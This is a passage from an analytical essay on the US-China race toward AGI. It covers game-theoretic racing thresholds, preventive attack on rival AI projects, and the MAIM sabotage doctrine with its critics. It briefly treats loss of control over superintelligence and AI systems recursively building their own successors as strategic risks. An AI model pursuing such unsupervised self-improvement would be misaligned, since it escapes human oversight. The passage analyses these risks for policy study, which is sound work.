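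The channel would not correct a bad-faith model, because an official who expects China to lie will believe a call about a runaway agent only if the caller gives details the official can check. Those details might also reveal how the system works, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

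## From belief to racing: the security dilemma in numbers

An official who can't get a trustworthy answer from Beijing still has to decide whether America should race. The decision depends on how likely the official thinks China is to race, and on how good or bad each outcome would be. A short calculation combining the two shows how two governments that would both prefer restraint can end up racing.

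### When restraint is worth the risk

A state that wants security more than victory ranks mutual restraint first, because neither side cuts corners on safety. Racing alone comes second, since it wins a lead but costs money and makes an accident more likely. Mutual racing comes third because it has the same drawbacks without the lead. Holding back while the rival races comes last.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
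|---|---|---|
| State holds back | R = 10 | S = 2 |
| State races | T = 7 | P = 4 |

The numbers are invented, and only the differences between them matter. Let *p* be the chance, in the official's opinion, that the rival will race regardless of what the state does. Restraint is then worth (1 − *p*)R + *p*S on average, and racing is worth (1 − *p*)T + *p*P. Restraint is better when

*p* < (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

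R − T is what the state loses by racing against a rival that would have held back. P − S is what it loses by holding back against a racer. (They correspond to *F* and *M* in the earlier calculation about treating China as a racer.)

With these numbers the threshold is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The two officials who started at 0.7 want the same things and saw the same cooperative Chinese proposal, but they should now choose differently. The one who updated normally is at 0.54 and should choose restraint, which is worth 5.68 against 5.38 for racing. The one with a bad-faith model is still at 0.7 and should race, because racing is worth 4.9 and restraint 4.4.

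Suppose both officials come to believe that AGI would give its first owner a decisive lead, so that holding back against a racer would be ruinous. If S falls to −8, the threshold drops to 3/(3 + 12), or 0.2, and both should race, even though neither has changed their mind about China. Persuading officials to race therefore doesn't require proof that China is racing, as long as they are frightened enough of losing.

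Robert Jervis set out the general logic in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Cooperation is more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate, when being exploited does little harm and exploiting the other brings little gain, and when mutual cooperation is much better for both sides than mutual hostility. In the formula, the first condition lowers *p* and the rest raise the threshold.

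The formula helps only if R is greater than T. A state that would rather race alone than have both states show restraint should race whatever it believes about its rival. If both states have this preference, and both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

### How two cautious states start a race

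China also has to guess America's intentions. Suppose an American official puts the chance that China is a committed racer at 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6. A China that wanted only security might still race out of fear of America. If the official puts the chance that such a China would race at 0.4 too, the total chance of a Chinese race is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64. That is above the threshold, so America should race. A Chinese official with the same doubts about America would reach the same conclusion. Both countries then race, although each thinks the other is probably not a committed racer.

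*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* examines this kind of layered doubt, in which leaders worry about whether their counterparts are trustworthy and how those counterparts see them.

Racing then changes beliefs. Suppose the American official at 0.7 starts a crash programme. A Chinese official who had put the probability that America is a committed racer at 0.5 thinks a committed racer would certainly start such a programme, and a merely frightened America would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the Chinese official moves to 0.67, crosses the threshold and races. The American applies the same reasoning to China's response and moves from 0.7 to 0.82. Each can now cite the other's programme as evidence that the other was racing all along.

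The spiral might have stopped at its first step if the Chinese official had thought that a frightened America would start a crash programme nine times out of ten. The news would then have moved the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.53, and China would have held back. This assumes that a frightened America would stop once China showed restraint, though a real government might do so slowly or not at all. A spiral is therefore more likely when officials don't realise that their country frightens its rival.

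Andrew Kydd developed the formal theory of such spirals in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and calculates the minimum trust a state needs to cooperate, which is 0.4 in the first example above. In Kydd's theory, states can grow more hostile without any psychological bias, even when they reason correctly from limited information. But Kydd also concludes that most spirals are probably not tragic, meaning that at least one of the states usually wants more than security. That is a good reason not to assume that American and Chinese officials have simply misunderstood each other.

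It also matters whether each side knows what the other has misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap states in conflict. If American analysts mistake a routine Chinese training run for an attempt to pull ahead, and Beijing never learns of the mistake, Chinese officials see the American reaction as unprovoked.

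### What the race models assume about beliefs

RAND has published two game-theoretic reports on the AGI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either goes faster, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of finishing first.

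Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), which we can call *G*. If *G* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is greater, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

Putting these payoffs into the earlier formula gives a threshold of 1 − *G*/*c*. With A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, *G* is 2. An official who puts the danger, *c*, at 5 has a threshold of 0.6, and one who puts it at 2.5 has a threshold of 0.2. What officials think about the safety of AGI can therefore matter as much as what they think about China.

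Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and rewards the same way, which they list as one of the model's limitations. If the assumption fails, one government with a low estimate of the danger is enough to start a race. If Beijing put the danger at 1.5, it would accelerate whatever Washington did. Washington should then accelerate too, even if it put the danger at 5.

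In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI, and in the meantime they earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose *G* exceeds *c* by 3, and a country earns 1 more per round from steady development than from sprinting. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 25%. Two officials who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing if one expects AGI next year and the other expects it in 2045.

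The second RAND report, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. Root finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game worsens the rivalry in Root's model, whereas it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Adding the option of a pre-emptive strike worsens the rivalry further. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

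*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves out beliefs about the rival. In its model, each state's security equals its own capability minus the rival's, multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, so a state that pauses while the other continues always loses. Safety then falls to the lowest workable level. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that officials treat domination by a rival as an immediate threat and an AI disaster as a distant one.

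*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), instead allows an AI catastrophe to be worse than defeat and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of one. If officials fear catastrophe enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If they fear it much less and neither state is far ahead, both race. In between, restraint may depend on trust, as in the situation described at the start of this section, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

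Roussel and colleagues recognise that states act on how harmful they think losing control would be, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. Much of their evidence comes from scientists' open letters and from polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. These sources are weaker evidence about officials' views than about those of scientists and the public.

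### Does it help to know how far the rival has got?

More information about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this with an early and influential model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's level of safety. The model also includes enmity between teams, *e*. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

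For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1), skill counts for more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5), cutting corners counts for more (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams know they are close, the leader cuts safety until the other has nothing to gain by cutting further. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes the biggest risks, but it usually wins only if the other is weak too. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether taking risks would help them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but developers now know much more.

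In that model, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, measures how reliably the leader wins. A team that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1 and 65% of the time at *m* = 6. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, states gain more when they discover they are far apart and relax than they lose when they discover they are close.

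Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". They interpret this as an attempt to convince the Americans that they were hopelessly behind and should give up. But Moscow never proved its lead, so the Americans could only fear they were behind, and they built faster. Sputnik publicly demonstrated a Soviet lead that same month, but the gap was small, and America launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

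These cases illustrate the model without testing it. South Africa's neighbours, for example, could hardly have built a bomb whatever they knew.

How officials see AI affects which result applies. An official who expects a lead of a few months to settle the contest thinks *m* is high, and will find news that China is close especially alarming. There may also be no truly public information about AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, parties will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power.

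Knowledge of a rival's intentions, by contrast, can stop a race in the trust model, because good evidence that China wants only security lowers *p*. Abraham and colleagues therefore want ways for each country to verify the other's commitments. The risk is that inspectors sent to confirm restraint might also reveal that the race is close.

### Export controls since 2022

Export controls affect both the payoffs and the beliefs. They make restraint safer for an American official, because China is less likely to pull far ahead if it is short of chips. If they raise America's S from 2 to 3, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and even the official at 0.7 can hold back. For a Chinese official, the same controls make America look more hostile, which raises *p*, and make falling behind look worse, which lowers the threshold.

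American policy under Joe Biden partly fits the idea of using a lead to be careful. A year after the first sweeping chip controls, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He kept many of the chip controls, though he later allowed some sales. So his administration still tried to hold China back but did less to use the lead for safety.

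China's response only partly resembles a spiral. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips and Beijing's reported order to stop buying an Nvidia chip both followed American controls. But China had set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the sweeping controls, so it would probably have wanted its own chips anyway. The controls seem to have strengthened China's push for self-reliance more clearly than they strengthened any race to AGI.

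### Deregulation argued from China

Many American politicians have used China as a reason to regulate AI less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said America needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

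Abiri argues that the policy fails even on its own terms, partly because AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. In RAND's model, faster spread raises B, the prize for coming second. If B rises from 2 to 6 in the earlier example, the extra gain from accelerating halves, and the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Abiri mainly cites a fall in the performance gap from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A gap in test scores is a poor guide to how many months ahead the leader is, but the average lead reported by Epoch AI is also short, at seven months.

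Abiri also argues that well-designed rules don't slow companies down much. If that's right, a country would gain little speed by dropping them, and *x* would be close to one half. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI.

It's also unclear how much of the deregulation depended on beliefs about China. In January 2025 Trump told federal agencies to find ten rules to repeal for every new one, in industries unrelated to a race. Abiri thinks the argument survives because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. Officials who wanted fewer rules anyway would have found China a convenient reason to cut them.

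### The slowdown debate of September 2026

Trump rejected Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown within days, and he has used the race with China as an argument against international rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had made a similar argument after prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. It said a pause by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence, as Roussel and colleagues recount.

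"China won't stop" is a claim about *p*, but an official who says it may be motivated by fear that losing would be ruinous, or by a desire to win whatever China does. One way to distinguish these motives is to ask whether the official would slow down if inspectors could confirm that China had done so too. In November, Trump spoke in favor of joint guardrails with Xi but against controls on superintelligence, so his remarks are mixed evidence of whether he would slow down.

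Amodei wanted any slowdown to preserve the American lead, which would make restraint safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing. If mutual restraint that leaves China behind is worth 7.5 to a Chinese official instead of 10, the official's threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The terms of Amodei's proposal may therefore explain the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile reaction as much as a bad-faith model of America does.

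### Does a large lead buy time for safety?

Some people who fear an AI disaster want America to stay well ahead so that it can slow down near the end of the race. *Racing to the Precipice* supports them in one respect, because a larger lead makes the leader safer in its model. When both teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk. Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that widens the lead but makes the rival more hostile may not reduce the risk at all.

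A laggard may also take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up if hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak. But if hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same research. An American lead would then give the United States more time only if Beijing did not respond by taking more risks.

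The leader must also be willing to use the time. While American companies have been ahead, Washington has removed some safety rules as well as adding others. Qian found that officials in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, so they may never decide that it is time to use the lead they have.

In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If that stability comes from greater clarity about who is ahead, Emery-Xu and colleagues' result suggests that it depends on small leads not deciding the race.

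### Do companies set the pace?

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do. This is a strong assumption, because private investors fund most American AI and companies also race one another. In early 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told its AI staff that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for winning the AGI race. Several of Google's closest competitors were also in California, and these companies would still be competing with one another if China dropped out.

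Armstrong and colleagues modeled teams rather than states, so their model can include rivalry between companies in the same country. When enmity is high, μ = 2 and nobody knows any team's capability, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the model is right, an American official could be completely reassured about China and still see American companies take fewer precautions. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, if each team knows its own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

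The American and Chinese governments can still change the pace of AI development. Both already interfere in the chip trade, and either could require a licence for the largest training runs. But American officials who believe that China will race regardless have a reason not to step in, which leaves companies freer to race.

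## Fear of a decisive lead and the case for preventive attack

A government that expects to lose the race to AGI can speed up, or it can try to stop its rival from finishing. It could corrupt a training run, cut the power to a data centre, kill researchers or fire missiles at a chip factory. Karl Mueller describes such options in a chapter of the 2025 volume from RAND and Perry World House, and notes that states have used or considered nearly all of them against countries developing nuclear weapons. A country that already had AGI might also attack, to stop anyone else from getting it.

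An attack of this kind looks sensible only to an official who believes that the rival is close to AGI, that its lead would be decisive and lasting, and that the attack would work without unacceptable consequences. American officials faced similar questions in 1963 and 1964, when they considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme. They knew that China was close to a test, and some thought that air strikes or sabotage could destroy the main sites. But a State Department study concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack, and President Johnson's advisers decided against one in September 1964, a month before China tested its bomb.

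*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive lead. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because a gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The paper adds that any attack must come before the system is finished, because if other states could still deter its owner afterwards, the lead was never decisive. An official who accepts this reasoning has to act on incomplete evidence.

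### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

If America were about to build AGI, Chinese leaders might prefer to fight even if America sincerely intended to leave China alone, because of the commitment problem James Fearon described in 1995.

Suppose the two countries dispute something worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each of them 1. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 5 − 1, or 4, to China. An equal split for ten years would be worth 5 to each country, so both would prefer it to war. But if America gets AGI after one year, China's chance of winning falls to 10%. Fighting over the remaining nine years would then be worth 0.9 − 1, which is less than zero, so China would have to accept whatever America offered. Even if America gave up the whole prize in the first year, China could count on only 1, compared with 4 from fighting now.

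America would gladly agree to the equal split, but nobody could make it keep the agreement once it had AGI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply the same reasoning to Russia, which they think would not be reassured by American promises. Even a Chinese official who trusted the current president would have to worry about the next one, so the problem can arise without an enemy image of America. American writing has also given Chinese officials reasons to worry about American intentions. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, which called for "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

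Threats of retaliation may not prevent an attack if peace looks hopeless. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. He therefore considers ways to make peace more attractive, such as joint AI development between American and Chinese companies, greater openness, or deliberately leaving American data centres exposed to attack. Leaving them exposed would be hard to arrange because private companies own the many data centres. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, but a country with a decisive lead could stop providing them.

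### A simple test

A short formula combines the three beliefs. Attack looks worthwhile when

*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Here *s* is the chance that the attack works, *q* is the chance policymakers give to the rival otherwise gaining a decisive lead, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. If *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *C* is 15, attacking has the lower expected loss only when *q* is above 0.3.

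*q* is the product of two of these beliefs. An official who puts the chance that China will reach AGI first at 0.7, and the chance that its lead would then be decisive at 0.4, has a *q* of 0.28 and should not attack. If the official raises the second figure to 0.5, *q* becomes 0.35 and an attack looks worthwhile. As with racing, officials can come to favour an attack without learning anything new about China.

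A cost of 15 could also combine 5 for the operation itself with 10 for a 10% chance of a war that would cost 100. The table shows how the threshold changes when an official revises one or more estimates. All the numbers are invented.

| Attack | *s* | *L* | *C* | Worthwhile if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike on data centres | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Open strike, but the rival has dispersed its computers | 0.2 | 100 | 15 | 0.75 |
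| Open strike, with an even chance of a ruinous war | 0.5 | 100 | 55 | Never |
| Open strike, but the rival's lead would be bearable | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | Never |
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 0.20 |

Covert sabotage usually fails, but it is the easiest attack to justify because the attacker has little to lose. An official who is too unsure of China's progress to order an air strike might still approve sabotage. Mueller thinks threats of retaliation would do little to deter it, since the attacker expects to stay hidden, although operations small enough to hide may also do less damage.

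The formula assumes that a successful attack ends the danger permanently, but an attack may only delay the rival. If success would cut *q* from 0.4 to 0.2, the open strike gains 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10, and loses more than that. An attack can also make the rival try harder. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid had pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme.

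The formula also compares attacking only with doing nothing. A government could instead race, negotiate, protect its own systems or wait for better intelligence, though the rival may use the time to protect itself too. The formula also doesn't account for a rival making the same calculation. If each side expects the other to strike, each has a pre-emptive motive as well as a preventive one, and the danger can rise quickly in a crisis. Law and morality enter the formula only as part of *C*. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

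### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a plan with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to disrupt any rival project that looks like a bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance. It would start with small covert operations, such as degrading a training run, and escalate to larger cyberattacks and physical damage if the rival continued. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI is currently easy to sabotage. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and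 a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Proponents of MAIM expect it to bring stability because a state that foresees sabotage has less reason to try for a decisive lead. Each step up the escalation ladder also warns the rival and gives it a chance to stop. Protecting a project against attack would take money and time away from research. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments would eventually prefer inspections to constant spying and sabotage, so that MAIM would lead to an enforceable agreement. They present MAIM as a temporary way to get through some dangerous years.

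Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before a rival has attacked anyone. The proposal uses the term "preemption", but the attacks it describes would be preventive. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. Either description could fit, depending on whether the sabotaged project really was a bid for dominance or only looked like one from outside.

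MAIM depends on a fairly specific image of the rival. The rival's leaders must be calculating enough to abandon a bid for dominance that they expect to fail, and strong enough to restrain their own companies. They must also understand what AI could do, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to this as American ones. This image is close to the realpolitik picture of war. An official with an enemy image of China might expect Beijing to pursue dominance regardless of the consequences, in which case the threat of sabotage would not deter it and only the attack itself would be left. An official who holds the spiral model would expect sabotage to convince Beijing that it needed superintelligence sooner.

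### The critics and the authors' replies

Critics first doubt that a state could define what it forbids its rivals to do. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, because everybody would recognise a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and build their own successors.

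*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this line is too close to the danger and too easy to approach gradually. AI already helps researchers build better AI, and its share of the work can grow a little at a time, so there may be no clear moment when a rival crosses the line. David Abecassis made a different objection, that the final stage might take only days or weeks. MIRI does not oppose force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states enforcing a ban on frontier AI should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

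Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years to respond, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test what counts as sufficient. This is a good argument against demanding an exact line, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because the US government would notice at once if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, while a Chinese laboratory could automate its research without any outward sign.

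MIRI also finds the plan for detection circular. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Even developers often cannot predict what their next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and later add measures such as checking the location of chips. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it would use so much energy and equipment and so many researchers. Those signs may reveal that the project exists, but an official deciding whether to attack also needs to know how close it is to success.

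Dispersed computing makes sabotage less likely to work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither America nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks also have limits. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Data centres differ in hardware and ownership, so defenders might discover an attack before it spread far. If saboteurs corrupted a model, its developer could restore an earlier copy.

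Threatening sabotage may not deter a state if the sabotage would only delay its project. Rehman and colleagues observe that the state loses the project if it gives it up, and roughly the same happens if it continues and its rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still slow a determined state and push it towards less risky research methods, and that the threats can escalate. MIRI agrees that escalation would make the threat stronger, but warns that attacking targets unrelated to AI would bring both countries much closer to war.

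The most worrying objection to MAIM is that a government could wrongly conclude that its rival has crossed the line. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. Suppose two governments each review the other's programme every three months, with a 2% chance of making this mistake each time. Over five years and 40 reviews, there would be a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A false alarm need not lead to an attack, but under MAIM, the government would have to take it seriously.

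Fear of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a country that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes might be able to block any later attack. A commentary from the Lowy Institute goes further and argues that deterrence fails if the winner takes everything. Each country would then have a reason to launch an unfinished, unsafe system before the other does.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of the complaints about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are about the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other with or without MAIM. They are right that the temptation would exist anyway, but publishing a doctrine can make it worse, because armed forces then prepare to act on ambiguous evidence and the rival expects them to. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computers in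 data centres. These are easier to see, but banning them would mean giving up many ordinary uses of AI.

### The trap in the argument for racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument and show that those assumptions also make racing dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive lead, and other governments know this, an American effort to build it first gives China and Russia a strong reason to attack. They think America could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not realize how important superintelligence is, if America could hide its progress, or if China thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself.

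None of these conditions helps the case for racing. If China had not noticed superintelligence, America would not need to hurry. Hiding such a large project is unlikely to work. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. Similarly, China can keep up if its spies can steal American research, but has more reason to use force if they can't.

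*The Manhattan Trap* argues that part of the danger comes from AI itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control a superintelligence, though they don't estimate how likely humans are to lose control of one. The few people in charge of such a system would have power over their own country as well as its rivals, which could end American democracy even if America won.

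The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In its example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, one gets 2 and the other gets nothing. The racer must be the one that gets 2 for the game to be a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, the racing threshold from the previous section is about 0.89, so a government should hold back unless it thinks the probability that its rival will race is higher than that.

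That conclusion depends on how large the government thinks the dangers are. In another of the paper's examples, America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one. The choice reverses only when Katzke and Futerman add the risks of war and of tyranny at home.

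They are also optimistic about inspections, because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors could hardly check one without exposing secrets about the other. Their argument is about military AI, and a state might use AI in its weapons without trying to build superintelligence. But so far the companies most likely to build superintelligence are the ones that sell ordinary AI.

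Because *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that governments understand superintelligence correctly, it doesn't distinguish a real decisive lead from a mistaken belief in one. A rival that believed the lead was decisive would be about as likely to attack in either case, but the risk that humans would lose control depends on what the technology can actually do.

### Would AGI overturn nuclear deterrence?

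Fearon himself doubts that AGI would create a commitment problem on this scale between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Perry World House, he argues that a country with AGI still could not safely invade one that can destroy its cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States, and American economic growth has not changed that.

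A state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its rival's weapons in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers and destroy them at the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow it with force. The rival could also use decoys and disconnect its systems from outside networks.

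A perfect missile shield would not be enough either, because a desperate state could deliver its bombs in other ways. Fearon doubts that a country that cannot keep out drug smugglers could keep out small nuclear devices. He accepts that he would have no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in that case.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, though they say much less than Fearon about how this would work. Their stronger argument is about risk, that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong. Suppose an official thinks Fearon is probably right but sees a 30% chance that he is wrong. If the official also thinks China has a 70% chance of reaching AGI first, *q* is 0.21. In the table above, that is too low for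 an open strike but just high enough for covert sabotage.

A lead could also matter without being decisive everywhere. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks improvements in first-strike weapons could lead to costly arms races and make crises more dangerous. But his greatest fear is that AGI would help terrorists and other small groups make biological weapons and spread propaganda. In his view, AGI is dangerous, but governments that believe in a decisive lead could panic over the wrong danger.

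Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the new products. This argument is weaker if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, as "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, predicts.

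### When belief is the danger

Kreps, who argues for faster AGI development in the Perry World House volume, thinks uncertainty is a greater danger than the technology. She considers the long period before AGI the most dangerous time, because governments don't know what their rivals can do or how they will react. She expects this period to last 15 to 30 years and would prefer it to be shorter and more open, with companies publishing test results and information about their computing power. She adds that governments might later use AGI to simulate crises and discover where they had misunderstood each other.

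Openness would lower *q* if it showed that a rival was not about to win, but it could make matters worse if it showed that the rival was close, as in some of the race models. Kreps also recognises that a government hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks the speed itself is dangerous because companies in a hurry neglect safety. He also warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent will soon be useless may feel compelled to strike first.

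Mueller puts the most weight on what leaders expect from AGI, which he writes matters more for deterrence than the speed of progress towards it. He advises the country ahead in the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, especially when its rival is already nervous. The American government has limited influence over such exaggeration, since companies and individuals attract investment by making the largest claims.

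Mueller also warns against assuming that Beijing wants to attack. If China is a fast follower, its leaders may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and expect to make better use of it afterwards. They would have good reason to steal American research but not to destroy it. An American official who believes that China is in an all-out race could easily mistake espionage for sabotage, since both require breaking into the same computers.

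Mazarr's reading of current opinion is fairly reassuring. He reports that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a long competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best models. He thinks these views could change if a sudden breakthrough made one country fear a strategic defeat. This is one analyst's summary of other reports, not a survey of officials.

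### Making attack less tempting

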